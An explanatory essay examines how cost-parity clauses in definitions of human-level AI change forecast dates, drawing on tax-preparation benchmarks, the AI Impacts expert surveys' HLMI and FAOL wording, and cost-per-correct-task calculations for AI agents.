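# Cost conditions in definitions of human-level AI: when machines must do tasks more cheaply than human workers

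## What a cost condition adds to a definition of human-level AI

Human-level AI is a loose term for artificial intelligence that can do approximately everything a human can do. Forecasters use it and several related terms for a future point whose date they try to estimate. Some definitions of that point consider only ability, while others also require machines to do the work as well as people for no more than people would cost. A cost condition in such a definition is a cost-parity clause. The best-known wording comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), a survey that asked AI researchers when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

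Forecasts of human-level AI need a definition of the term. Without one, if one researcher answers 2035 and another 2060, they may disagree about the technology or may have pictured different events, and nobody can check either answer later. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, reported that people often call "human-level AI" a meaningless or misleading term, and she partly agreed. One problem is that skills improve at different rates, so a machine that finally acquires the last human skill will be far better than humans at many others, as computers already are at arithmetic. Another is that the term covers both a machine that replicates human cognitive behaviour at any cost and a machine that does so at the price of a human. The first could plausibly arrive years earlier, yet people often imagine the two arriving together.

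### Four events behind "AI can do it"

Someone who says that AI can do a task may have any of four events in mind:

- Some system does the task once to the required standard, at whatever cost. This is the first achievement.
- A system does the task reliably, so that whoever hands it over can count on the result.
- A correctly finished task costs no more from AI than from a human worker. This is cost parity, and the time between first achievement and cost parity is the lag to parity.
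- People adopt the system and in fact hand the task over.

Preparing a US federal income tax return is a useful example because researchers have tested it in several ways. It also shows that the four events can happen in a different order from the one above.

The date of the first achievement depends on how much of the job counts. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of the tax software company Column Tax, divides tax filing into collecting the documents, entering the information into tax software, and calculating the return. It tests four AI models on the calculation alone, using 51 invented and fairly simple returns with every input supplied. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got every evaluated line right on 32.35% of returns. So by mid-2025 AI had calculated some simple returns correctly, which is a first achievement for the calculation step but not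 for tax filing as a whole.

DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, later produced a harder test called *TaxLab*. It gives an AI agent (a model that works through many steps with software tools) some of a taxpayer's facts, a collection of official guidance and an empty workbook. The agent must notice what is missing and ask a simulated taxpayer for it. In 64.0% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly completed every field that an accountant had marked for checking. The 55 cases are synthetic, but the test covers much of a tax preparer's work, and the first achievement has also happened on this wider version of the task.

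How reliable AI systems look at preparing tax returns depends heavily on what counts as finished. On DAPLab's test, Claude Fable 5.1 filled in 91.9% of the marked fields correctly and reached the right final outcome on 81.8% of returns, but no model got every marked field right on more than 64.0% of returns. A human preparer who made a mistake on one return in three would lose most of their clients. On Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, which scores answers to tax questions against checklists, Claude Fable 5.1 scores between 73% and 88% in four of the categories with partial credit, but it passes every check on only 49.22% of questions. Small error rates also add up over many steps. Rivet's *TaxBench* points out that a system that is 99% accurate on each of ten judgements has roughly a 10% chance of making at least one mistake on the return.

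Rivet, an accounting firm, tests models on questions drawn from its own client work, so its results come from a vendor. On tax knowledge, the best models it tested answer correctly on the first try 84.2% of the time, and Rivet puts the chance of five correct answers in a row at 42.3%. The second figure is probably too low, because it is the first raised to the fifth power, which would be right only if all the questions were equally hard for the model. In practice errors cluster on certain kinds of question. DAPLab found that Claude Opus 5.5 went wrong on the deduction for medical and dental expenses at 5.2 times its average rate, so the same agent may be fairly dependable for a taxpayer without such expenses and poor for one who has them. Still, Bock and colleagues ran each model four times at each setting and found that scores fell steadily as they required more of the runs to be correct.

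An AI system's errors add to the cost of using it. The Star's *A word to the wise* (2026) describes a test in which The New York Times gave four chatbots eight fictional tax situations. The chatbots missed the correct refund or amount owed by more than $2,000 on average, which is far more than the price of using them.

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) estimates what an automated preparer would cost per tax return. If the system overstates the tax, the cost is the overpayment. If it understates the tax by a large amount, the cost is the legal penalty of 20% of the shortfall. If it declines to answer, a person must do the work, so the cost is $270, the official estimate of what an average American spends on filing. On 100 synthetic cases, DeepSeek-R1, calculating directly from the text of the law, got 74 right and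 26 wrong, at an average cost of $304. OpenAI's o3, translating each case into a formal program for a conventional logic engine to run, got 75 right and 15 wrong and left 10 unanswered, at an average cost of $47. The two systems were almost equally accurate, but o3's average cost was less than a fifth of the human figure. DeepSeek-R1's was above the human figure, though its margin of error is about $226 either way, so it may or may not cost more than a person. Neither average includes the cost of running the model.

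People already use AI for tasks it cannot yet do reliably alone. CBS News' *Should you use AI to file your taxes?* cites an Adobe poll in which about 26% of people were using AI to file their 2025 returns, up from 11% a year earlier. Tax experts interviewed for the article said that AI could not yet prepare an accurate return by itself. Many of the people polled were presumably only asking AI questions, such as what a deduction means, so the share who had it prepare their return is probably well below 26%.

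For professionals, responsibility for errors can instead discourage the use of AI. Thomson Reuters' *IRS Office of Professional Responsibility issues guidelines on AI use* (2026) reports that tax practitioners who use AI remain fully responsible for the accuracy of their work. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners* quotes the same IRS bulletin's statement that technology is "not a substitute for professional judgment". A firm under that rule has reason to keep paying someone to check the output. It might not adopt a system that costs less than its staff, or it might find that the cost of checking cancels the savings.

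### The clause as an inequality

A cost-parity clause compares two amounts:

AI cost per correctly finished task ≤ human cost per correctly finished task

The left-hand side of the inequality is the AI's cost per correctly finished task. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) calculates this by dividing the cost of one attempt by the probability that it succeeds. If an attempt costs $1 and works one time in four, a correct result costs $4 on average, assuming that attempts are independent and that recognising a correct one costs nothing. If the model never succeeds, the cost is infinite. The inequality therefore tests ability as well as price, since no fall in prices will satisfy it for a task that AI cannot do at all.

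Training creates a model by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit a large body of data. The developer pays for training up front, and the cost is the same however often people later use the model. Inference is running the trained model on a task, which costs money every time. Language models read and write text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Providers charge per token, so the basic cost of an attempt is the number of tokens multiplied by the price per token. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation by a computer. The number of FLOP measures how much computing a job takes, and FLOP per second measures how fast a machine works.

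The inequality looks precise, but nobody can evaluate it without filling five blanks.

1. Which tasks? The clause may cover one task, one occupation or everything people are paid to do. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014), a reference page from a research project on the future of AI, gives two awkward cases. If a small group of customers will always prefer human waiters, a demand that AI compete in every useful skill would fail over something that makes no large difference. If machines replace all hairdressers with slightly worse but very cheap haircuts, it is unclear whether they have done the hairdresser's task. The required standard is therefore part of this blank, as the tax tests also showed.

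2. Which human? A return may come from an accountant at a large firm, a seasonal preparer or the taxpayer at the kitchen table, and their costs differ widely. Erol and colleagues use an expert qualified for the particular problem and assume that this expert is almost always right, which lets them treat the expert's pay as the whole human cost. A less careful human would cost more per correct result, just as a less accurate model does.

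3. Which machine? It may be a model by itself, a model with other software, or a model with a person checking. In the experiments by Jurayj and colleagues, o3 got 56 of the 100 cases right when it calculated directly, at an average cost of $6,432, against $47 when it had the logic engine. Conventional tax software complicates things further. Given correct inputs it already calculates returns so dependably that Bock and colleagues used it as their answer key. Whether an AI system that calls on such software has prepared the return "unaided" is for the definition to settle.

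4. Which costs? The narrowest reading counts inference alone. Wider ones add penalties, checking, or a share of the training bill. Jurayj and colleagues leave out inference and charge nothing for small understatements of tax, and both choices flatter the machine. The human side has gaps of its own. The official estimate behind their figure is $270 *and* 13 hours per taxpayer, and they count only the $270. Valuing the taxpayer's time at, say, $20 an hour would add $260 and nearly double the amount that AI has to beat.

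5. Prices at what date? Token prices and wages both change, so a comparison holds only for the day of its prices. A forecaster must also decide whether a price has to be on offer to buyers or merely achievable in principle. AI Impacts asks whether the AI must have been built at all, and whether it must be available in some particular marketplace, quantity or price range.

### How the clause can move a date

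In a hypothetical example, a laboratory builds a system in 2030 that prepares any individual's tax return without error, using $20,000 of computing each time, while a competent human charges $300. Under a definition with no cost condition, AI reaches the milestone for this task in 2030. A cost-parity clause delays the milestone until the machine's price falls by a factor of about 67, which happens in about 2036 if the price halves every year, or 2033 if it halves every six months. The system's ability does not change in the meantime, so two forecasters who agree about that ability can give dates several years apart because only one of them has the clause in mind.

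The date can also move for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Where tax preparers earn more, the same machine at the same price reaches parity sooner, so a system might meet the cost condition in one country but not in another. A rise in the price of computing could even undo parity, though it couldn't undo a machine's first success at the task. In some cases the condition adds no delay. If running the model costs very little from the beginning, as it does when a chatbot answers a tax question, parity depends mainly on errors becoming rare or cheap enough, and much of the lag is due to the time it takes to make the model reliable.

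Grace and colleagues adapted their definition from an earlier survey, which required only that a machine match an ordinary person in most professions. Theirs required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They noted that surveys with less demanding definitions should, other things being equal, give earlier dates. Because their definition both raised the standard of performance and added a cost condition, comparing the two surveys cannot show how many years the cost condition accounts for.

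AI Impacts says the two kinds of definition suit different questions. Human-level AI at any cost is relevant to how people will react to such a system and whether it might acquire resources by illicit means. Human-level AI at human cost is relevant to the replacement of workers, very fast economic growth, and a possible sharp speedup in AI development as AI systems do more of the research. An AI that does one person's work for ten billion dollars a year, to use AI Impacts' example, might well alarm a government, but it would be too expensive for an employer to use for work such as preparing tax returns.

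## How surveys of AI researchers word and read "better and more cheaply"

The most quoted forecasts of human-level AI come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts has run four times since 2016 among researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Both of its main questions about human-level AI include the condition that machines do the work more cheaply than human workers. Taken literally, the answers are forecasts of when machines will be both better and cheaper than people, but it is not clear how much respondents considered cost.

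### Two definitions and four waves

Some respondents forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the wording they saw. It keeps the first survey's requirement that unaided machines do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were also told to ignore any aspect of a task in which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption".

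Other respondents forecast full automation of labor (FAOL). An occupation counts as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The same two instructions apply. FAOL arrives when all occupations are fully automatable. In the definition's restatement, "machines could be built" to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

The jury instruction excludes an advantage that only humans can have. A court may refuse to seat a machine however well it weighs evidence, and without the exclusion, that refusal would postpone the milestone indefinitely. Machines must still weigh evidence better and more cheaply than human jurors. The feasibility instruction keeps adoption out of the forecast, so if a machine could drive a lorry for less than a driver costs, the task counts even if every haulage firm keeps its drivers.

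Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, average the curves, and report the year in which the average reaches 50%.

| Survey fielded | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

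The 2022 survey had 738 participants, and the 2023 survey had 2,778. Of the 2023 participants, 1,714 forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 forecast full automation of labor (FAOL). The first announcement of the 2022 results gave a forecast of 2059 for HLMI, which later changes to the code and data cleaning moved to 2060.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the results of the latest wave. According to Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, the survey team published them in September 2026, more than 18 months after collecting the answers. The team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio reports that the team warns that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less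 and less at the six venues from which the sample comes. Those researchers presumably also know the most about what the newest models cost to run.

The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then became 13 years earlier in a single year and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. The date for FAOL first became 28 years later, then 66 years earlier. These changes are not direct evidence about costs. A respondent could have given an earlier date because models had become more capable, because they had become cheaper, or because the launch of ChatGPT had changed the general mood.

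### Hard cases for the wording

The definitions leave several choices to anyone who applies them to a particular task. The examples below are invented.

The same piece of work must be both better and cheaper than a human's. Suppose that a human translator charges $400 for a contract, one AI system produces a better translation for $5,000, and another produces a worse one for $1. Neither system meets both conditions. If different systems could each meet one, the cost condition would rule out almost nothing, since a cheap and bad machine exists for nearly any task. Two systems can still share the work, because "unaided" excludes help from people but not from other machines. If the $1 system writes a draft and the expensive one corrects the difficult passages, and the result is better than the translator's and costs $200 in all, machines have done the task better and more cheaply.

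It is less clear whether one system has to do everything. Respondents read the word "machines", which could mean thousands of specialised programs. AI Impacts' glossary for the survey describes HLMI as "AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task", which sounds more like a single general system. Respondents who pictured a single system were forecasting a different technical achievement from those who pictured many programs, and probably a different cost.

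A strict reader of "better" would conclude that HLMI is impossible, because people can already count the coins in a till without error and no machine can do it better. A machine that matched human quality at a hundredth of the price would also fail to meet the definition. Most respondents presumably read the phrase as "at least as well and for less money", which is close to what an employer would want to know.

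Because the definition of HLMI says "every" task, HLMI arrives only when machines can do the last remaining task both better and more cheaply than people. Suppose there are 10,000 tasks, and in 2035 machines become able to do all of them better than people and all but one more cheaply. The remaining task is clearing gutters on old houses, where the robot costs $900 an hour and doesn't become cheaper than a person until 2060. A definition without the cost clause gives 2035, while the literal wording of HLMI gives 2060. The jury instruction doesn't exclude this task, because nobody needs the gutter cleaner to be human. The cost clause can therefore make the last task a physical chore that requires expensive machinery, rather than an intellectually difficult task.

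Few people would say that human-level AI had not arrived just because humans still cleaned gutters better or more cheaply, so respondents may well have given dates for nearly all tasks rather than every task. In that case their dates are too early for the definition as written. Thinking of more tasks can also only push back the date by which machines can do them all, so a respondent who spends ten minutes thinking of awkward tasks will tend to give a later date than one who spends ten seconds.

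Development costs are the clearest difference between the two definitions. HLMI requires that machines *can* do the tasks, which suggests that the machines exist, while FAOL requires only that they *could be built*. An occupation might have only 200 workers worldwide, each costing $60,000 a year. If a machine to replace one worker cost $5,000 a year to run, but the technology first cost $500 million to develop, replacing all 200 workers would save $11 million a year, and the project would take about 45 years to recover its development cost even without interest. The occupation would be fully automatable if only running costs counted, but not if development costs were included, and the same may be true of many small occupations. The instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" supports counting only running costs, since whether anybody would pay for the project seems to be a question about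 adoption. But a reader could reasonably reply that a machine that never earns back its development cost isn't cheaper than the workers.

The definitions also don't specify whose wage the machine has to beat. "Human workers" could mean the typical worker, the worker the machine would replace, or the cheapest competent worker anywhere. If a telephone support agent costs $25 an hour in one country and $3 in another, a machine that costs $10 an hour already undercuts the higher wage, but would need about 21 months to undercut the lower one if its price halved every year. The wage could also be today's or that of the forecast year, which automation may have changed. Some tasks, such as putting one's own child to bed, have no wage, and the word "workers" leaves it unclear whether they count.

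*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and longer version of the 2025 article, reports that respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the others. If respondents had mainly compared machines with the wages they grew up around, many of those educated in Asia should have given later dates, because a low wage is harder to undercut. The finding gives no sign that local wages had much influence on the answers, but it is weak evidence, since Asia includes high-wage countries and the groups surely differ in other ways.

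The jury instruction complicates the cost comparison. A customer may pay a painter $2,000 for a portrait partly because a person painted it. If respondents ignore that aspect of the task, they should presumably also ignore the part of the price it accounts for, and compare the machine's cost with what the painter would charge for the picture alone, which nobody knows. The same problem arises wherever customers are paying partly for human involvement.

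### The gap between tasks and occupations

In every wave, the 50% year for FAOL has been more than half a century later than the one for HLMI. The two ought to arrive at about the same time, because occupations consist of tasks, and if machines do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation would be left. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they do not know the reason for it. Portfolio reports that the team is still unsure after the latest wave. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asked whether respondents really expect people to have AI that does everything better than they do and then "effectively sit on that for several generations".

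Both definitions require machines to do the work more cheaply than human workers, so this requirement alone cannot explain the gap. It could contribute only if respondents applied it differently to occupations than to tasks.

They might have had a reason to do so, because machines can be cheaper than a person at every task, at least where there is enough of it, and still be more expensive at the whole occupation. Suppose the caretaker of a small hotel does twelve different tasks a day and costs $160, or about $13 a task. A specialised machine for each task rents for $60 a day and could do its task twelve times a day, at $5 each. In a large hotel that keeps it busy, each machine is cheaper than the caretaker at its task. The small hotel needs each task only once a day, so it would pay $720 for twelve machines that mostly stand idle, and the caretaker is cheaper. But a general-purpose robot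 that did all twelve tasks would remove this difference between tasks and occupations, and it is hard to believe that idle machines account for 69 years.

The 2024 version of the article suggests several other explanations for the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". This would explain much of the gap only if a large share of those who forecast FAOL expected a catastrophe or something close to it. Grace and colleagues also suggest, based on testing the questions, that people may think of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. Or they may take FAOL to require that employers adopt the machines, although the question's wording rules this out. Respondents who confused feasibility with adoption would add decades to their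 forecasts to allow for slow change in firms and laws, and prices would have little to do with the gap.

The order of the questions seems at least as likely a cause. Before the FAOL question, respondents forecast when four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated. They then named an existing occupation they expected to be among the last to become fully automatable, and forecast its date. Someone who has just done this has that occupation in mind when forecasting the date for all occupations. The people who forecast HLMI were not asked these questions first.

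The occupations respondents named also count slightly against the idea that expensive robots explain the late dates. Computer and mathematical occupations were the most common category, with 91 answers, followed by life, physical and social science (77), healthcare practitioners and technical staff (56), management (49), and arts, design, entertainment, sports and media (39). Surgeons and nurses work with their hands, but most of the other occupations in these groups depend mainly on thinking or on dealing with people. If respondents had been worried about the price of robots, builders, plumbers and electricians would probably have been among the most common answers.

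### What the answers say about the cost condition

The survey also has questions with no cost condition, in which respondents forecast when 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a payment-processing website from scratch, will be "feasible". A task is feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year, whether or not it would choose to. A task can therefore count as feasible even if the machine would cost far more than human workers.

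In 2023 the aggregate forecast gave AI a 50% chance of wiring a new home within 17 years, of proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals within 22 years, and of reaching HLMI within 24 years. The theorem forecast covers one difficult task at any cost, while HLMI requires machines to do every task more cheaply than human workers, yet the two dates are only two years apart. Respondents may have expected costs to fall so quickly that machines would become cheaper than humans almost as soon as they could do a task. They may also have ignored the words "more cheaply", or not checked their answers against each other. About 250 people forecast each narrow task, presumably mostly different people for each one, so nobody had to make the dates consistent.

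The survey also estimated the time to human-level performance without asking for a date. Respondents said what fraction of the way to human level their own area of AI had come since they began working in it, and the estimate assumed that progress would continue at the same rate. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, five years sooner than HLMI. This difference is not a measure of the clause's effect, because the projection covers one area at a time while HLMI covers everything.

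An experiment could measure the effect of the cost clause. A random half of the respondents would read "better and more cheaply than human workers" and the other half only "better than human workers", with everything else the same. Grace and colleagues randomly varied several things in 2023, including whether respondents forecast tasks or occupations, and whether a description of AI safety research included an extra example about bias. None of the variations they report changed the cost wording. It is therefore unknown whether the clause makes the forecast dates later, and by how many years.

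The survey is probably large enough to detect a big effect. The 13-year drop in the HLMI forecast between 2022 and 2023 was statistically significant (p = .0001) in a test that used only about half of the respondents. If the clause added a decade to the forecast, a split of similar size would have a good chance of detecting it, but it might not detect an effect of two or three years.

Comparing separate surveys is a poor substitute for such an experiment. The closest candidate is Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey of researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. Grace and colleagues report that it went to 2,652 people and that 524 took part. Those people answered in a different year, and Zhang and colleagues worded the questions themselves. The forecast date for HLMI moved by 13 years between 2022 and 2023 with essentially the same question, so we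 could learn very little about the effect of one phrase in a definition from a difference of that size between two surveys.

### How much the form of the question moves the date

The researchers did test two versions of the question that should produce the same forecast from a person with settled beliefs. They asked half of the respondents in how many years there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and asked the other half how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023, the 50% point was 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second. The published forecast of 2047, which is 24 years after the survey, combines the two groups' answers with equal weight.

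Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the answers before any curve-fitting, and they show the difference just as clearly. When respondents were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 20. When they were asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years, the median answer was 30%, and it reached 50% only at 40 years. The disagreement is greater for FAOL. Respondents asked for years gave medians of 40 years for a 10% chance and 70 years for a 50% chance, while those asked for probabilities gave a median of only 10% for within 50 years.

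Adamczewski, in a report that AI Impacts published, also reanalysed the 2023 data to see how much the method of analysis matters. He replaced the original type of curve, which often cannot pass through all three of a person's points, with one that always does. This change made hardly any difference to the overall result. He also used the median respondent's probability for each year instead of the mean used in the original analysis. Finally, he pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, reasoning that the two questions in principle describe the same event.

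| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His figure of 2110 for FAOL under the original method is slightly earlier than the published 2116. The most surprising result is in the last column of the table, where the pooled date for an 80% chance is earlier than both of the separate dates. Pooling alone would give a date between the two, but Adamczewski also uses the median instead of the mean. A minority of respondents think that automation will take many centuries, and some wrote "never", which was entered as 100 million years in the original analysis. Such answers hold the mean probability down long after most respondents have reached 80% or 90%, but they have little effect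 on the median. In the early years, a minority with very short timelines raises the mean in the same way, which is why the pooled date for a 20% chance is so much later than the one for HLMI.

Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement and very low confidence that the median is better than the mean, and he does not claim that 2073 is the correct answer. One argument against pooling is that if respondents had different events in mind when they answered about tasks and about occupations, a combined date describes neither event. Adamczewski also chose to weight the two questions equally, which he did by resampling the FAOL answers. More than twice as many people forecast HLMI as FAOL, so pooling the answers without reweighting them would have given an earlier date.

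He is much more confident that any summary should show how far respondents disagree. The middle half of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%. Some of that spread comes from differences in how the question was asked. He notes that a purist might say respondents lack a stable opinion more than they disagree.

Asking respondents for probabilities instead of years adds 17 years to the HLMI date. Adamczewski's choices together add 26, and asking about occupations instead of tasks adds 69. If researchers expected cost parity to come five years after the first achievement, and answered accordingly, readers couldn't detect that gap in the published dates, because these other effects are much larger. The survey is reasonable evidence that many researchers consider human-level AI possible within a few decades, but it doesn't show how many years to subtract to get a date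 for human-level AI at any cost.

### How the clause drops out when people quote the result

People who read about the forecasts second-hand often don't learn that there is a cost condition. In the original article, Grace and colleagues leave the condition out of their abstract, which describes the milestone that has a 50% chance by 2047 as "unaided machines outperforming humans in every possible task". They give the full definition only in the body.

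Later works can change the definition further. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites the 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL as an example of how framing affects answers. But it describes HLMI as AI that can carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This replaces "every task" with most professions and "better" with "at least as well", and it omits the condition that machines do the work more cheaply. The new wording resembles the less demanding definition that the 2016 survey replaced. Readers would reasonably conclude that researchers gave 2047 as the date for a much easier milestone.

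Reports of the results omit FAOL even more often. When AI Impacts first announced its 2022 results, *2022 ai expert survey results* led with 37 years to a 50% chance of HLMI and acknowledged that this figure "biasedly" left out the answers about FAOL. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. The sample is small, but it suggests that most readers see the HLMI date, which is the earlier of the two. This was one of his reasons for wanting a single pooled figure.

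## What a finished task costs when AI does it

Tokens may be only a small part of what an employer pays to have AI do a task. The employer also pays for failed attempts, for people to check the output, and for setting up and maintaining the system.

### Adding up the cost

Providers usually charge more per token for what a model writes than for what it reads. Suppose a firm uses an AI agent to write reports that cost $70 each when a person writes them. At every step the agent rereads the record of its earlier steps, so it reads far more than it writes. If it reads 1.5 million tokens at $2 per million and writes 200,000 at $15 per million, one attempt costs $6.

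If 60% of attempts succeed, a correct report costs $6 ÷ 0.6 = $10 in tokens. But somebody has to find out which reports are correct. Suppose that this takes $10 of an employee's time per report. The firm pays for a check on every attempt, including the failures, so it must add the cost of the check before dividing:

Cost per success = (cost of an attempt + cost of a check) ÷ success rate = ($6 + $10) ÷ 0.6 = $26.67

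Even if tokens were free, a correct report would cost $16.67. To lower that cost, the firm needs an agent that fails less often or whose reports are quicker to check.

The firm also has fixed costs. If it spends $50,000 on connecting the agent to its records and customising it, it recovers that money after about 1,154 reports, because each report saves $70 − $26.67 = $43.33. A firm that needs only 500 reports would lose money, since the set-up alone would add $100 to the cost of each. If maintenance costs $10,000 a year, the firm needs about 231 reports a year to cover it, and with fewer than that it would never recover the set-up cost.

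This calculation assumes that the employee catches every failure. If a quarter of the bad reports get through, the firm accepts 70% of attempts. Each accepted report then costs $16 ÷ 0.7 = $22.86, so careless checking makes the AI look cheaper. But one accepted report in seven is wrong. If a wrong report later costs the firm more than about $330, a person who makes no mistakes would have been cheaper.

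The calculation also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is often false. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has run agents several times on the same tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of these data which found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time. The figure would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent. An agent that has failed a task once is therefore more likely than average to fail it again.

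In the extreme case, the agent always succeeds on 60% of the reports and always fails on the other 40%. Retrying is useless, so the firm should have the agent try each report once and give the failures to a person. A report costs $6 + $10 + 0.4 × $70 = $44 on average, and the set-up takes about 1,923 reports to pay for itself. The success rate is 60% in both cases, so a firm can't calculate its costs from an average success rate alone.

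### The Cost-of-Pass framework

For each problem, Erol and colleagues take the lowest cost per success among the models, compare it with the cost of a human expert, and keep the lower figure. They call the average of these figures over all problems the frontier cost-of-pass. It is the least a buyer could expect to pay for a correct answer if they hired an expert for the problems where the models cost more or never succeed.

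The study tested ten models released between May 2024 and January 2025 on six sets of problems, running each model eight times per problem. It estimated the expert's cost from the time a problem takes and the top of the typical pay range. The table shows the best result from any single model when an expert takes over wherever the expert is cheaper.

| Problems | Time and hourly pay of the expert | Expert's cost per problem | Cost with the best model and an expert |
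|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 2–3 seconds at $20 | $0.02 | $0.00005 (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| BBQ (questions testing for social bias) | 24 seconds at $15 | $0.10 | $0.006 (GPT-4o) |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.7 minutes at $55 | $3.50 | $0.11 (o3-mini) |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 12 minutes at $60 | $12 | $0.21 (DeepSeek-R1) |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition mathematics) | 12 minutes at $100 | $20 | $2.03 (o3-mini) |
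| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 35 minutes at $100 | $58 | $8.07 (o1) |

In the harder rows, most of the money goes to the human expert. Each o3-mini attempt at an AIME problem cost about two cents, but a correct answer cost $2.03 on average. That is what one would expect if the model never solved three of the contest's 30 problems and an expert was paid $20 to solve each of those. The expert's pay would add $2.00 per problem across all 30, leaving about three cents for the model. GPT-4o mini has much cheaper tokens, but its average was $14.67 because the expert had to solve about 22 of the 30 problems.

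The cheapest kind of model therefore depends on the task. Nine of the ten models added two-digit numbers almost perfectly, so the result depended mostly on price. The tenth, Llama-3.1-8B, got only about 89% of the sums right, but its attempts were so cheap that it still had the lowest cost. The reasoning model o1, which writes out its working at length before it answers, spent 1.9 cents on an addition, almost as much as the person. Reasoning models were the cheapest on competition mathematics despite their high token prices, because they left fewer problems for the expert. These models are now old, and the cost of solving hard mathematics problems was halving every few months during the study period.

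When Erol and colleagues replaced American pay with Indian pay, the expert's cost for a GPQA question fell from $58 to about $29. The results shifted slightly towards the models with cheap tokens, because a failure costs less when the person who takes over is paid less.

The framework's main weakness is that its published results leave out the cost of checking whether an answer is correct. Erol and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a model that guesses at random on GPQA Diamond. Each correct answer from the guesser costs $0.00021, which makes it look tens of thousands of times cheaper than the best genuine result. But the guesser is right only one time in four, so if checking each answer cost $10, each correct answer would cost $40. Erol and colleagues say that users can add the cost of checking to the formula, and suggest excluding such guessers or requiring several successes in a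 row.

They also found that majority voting, in which a model answers three or four times and submits the most common answer, never lowered the cost of a correct answer. Free recognition affects this finding too, because buyers who can recognise a correct answer for free can ask again until they get one, and so have no reason to pay for votes. Where checking is expensive, voting could well be worth its cost.

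### Why cost can rise faster than the length of the task

A person who charges by the hour costs about twice as much for a task that takes twice as long, but an AI agent may cost much more than that because a longer task gives it more opportunities to fail.

METR measures an agent by its 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a simple model fits METR's results reasonably well. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, and a single failure ruins the whole task. Ord suggests that long tasks are chains of smaller ones and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

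If the time horizon is *h* hours, the chance of completing a task of *t* hours is 2^(−t/h). An agent with a four-hour horizon completes half of the four-hour tasks, a quarter of the eight-hour tasks and an eighth of the twelve-hour tasks. If the agent's work costs *c* dollars for each human-hour in the task, one attempt costs *c* × *t*, and dividing by the chance of success gives

Cost per success = c × t × 2^(t/h)

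The table uses c = $5 and h = 4, leaves out checking, and compares the result with a person who costs $70 an hour and always succeeds.

| Length of task in human-hours | Agent's chance of success | Agent's cost per success | Person's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | $6 | $70 |
| 8 | 25% | $160 | $560 |
| 24 | 1.6% | $7,680 | $1,680 |

The agent is cheaper for tasks of up to about 15 hours, where 2^(t/h) equals 70 ÷ 5. For long tasks, cost parity depends more on reliability than on the price of tokens. Halving the price of the agent's work raises the 15-hour limit by only four hours, while doubling the time horizon raises it to about 30 hours.

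One objection is that the failure rate may not be constant. If it were, an agent's 80% time horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. Agents fail at short tasks more often than a constant failure rate would predict, and the curves that fit the data better also predict more success at very long tasks. Ord has since changed his mind, and wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate", meaning a constant chance of failing in each minute.

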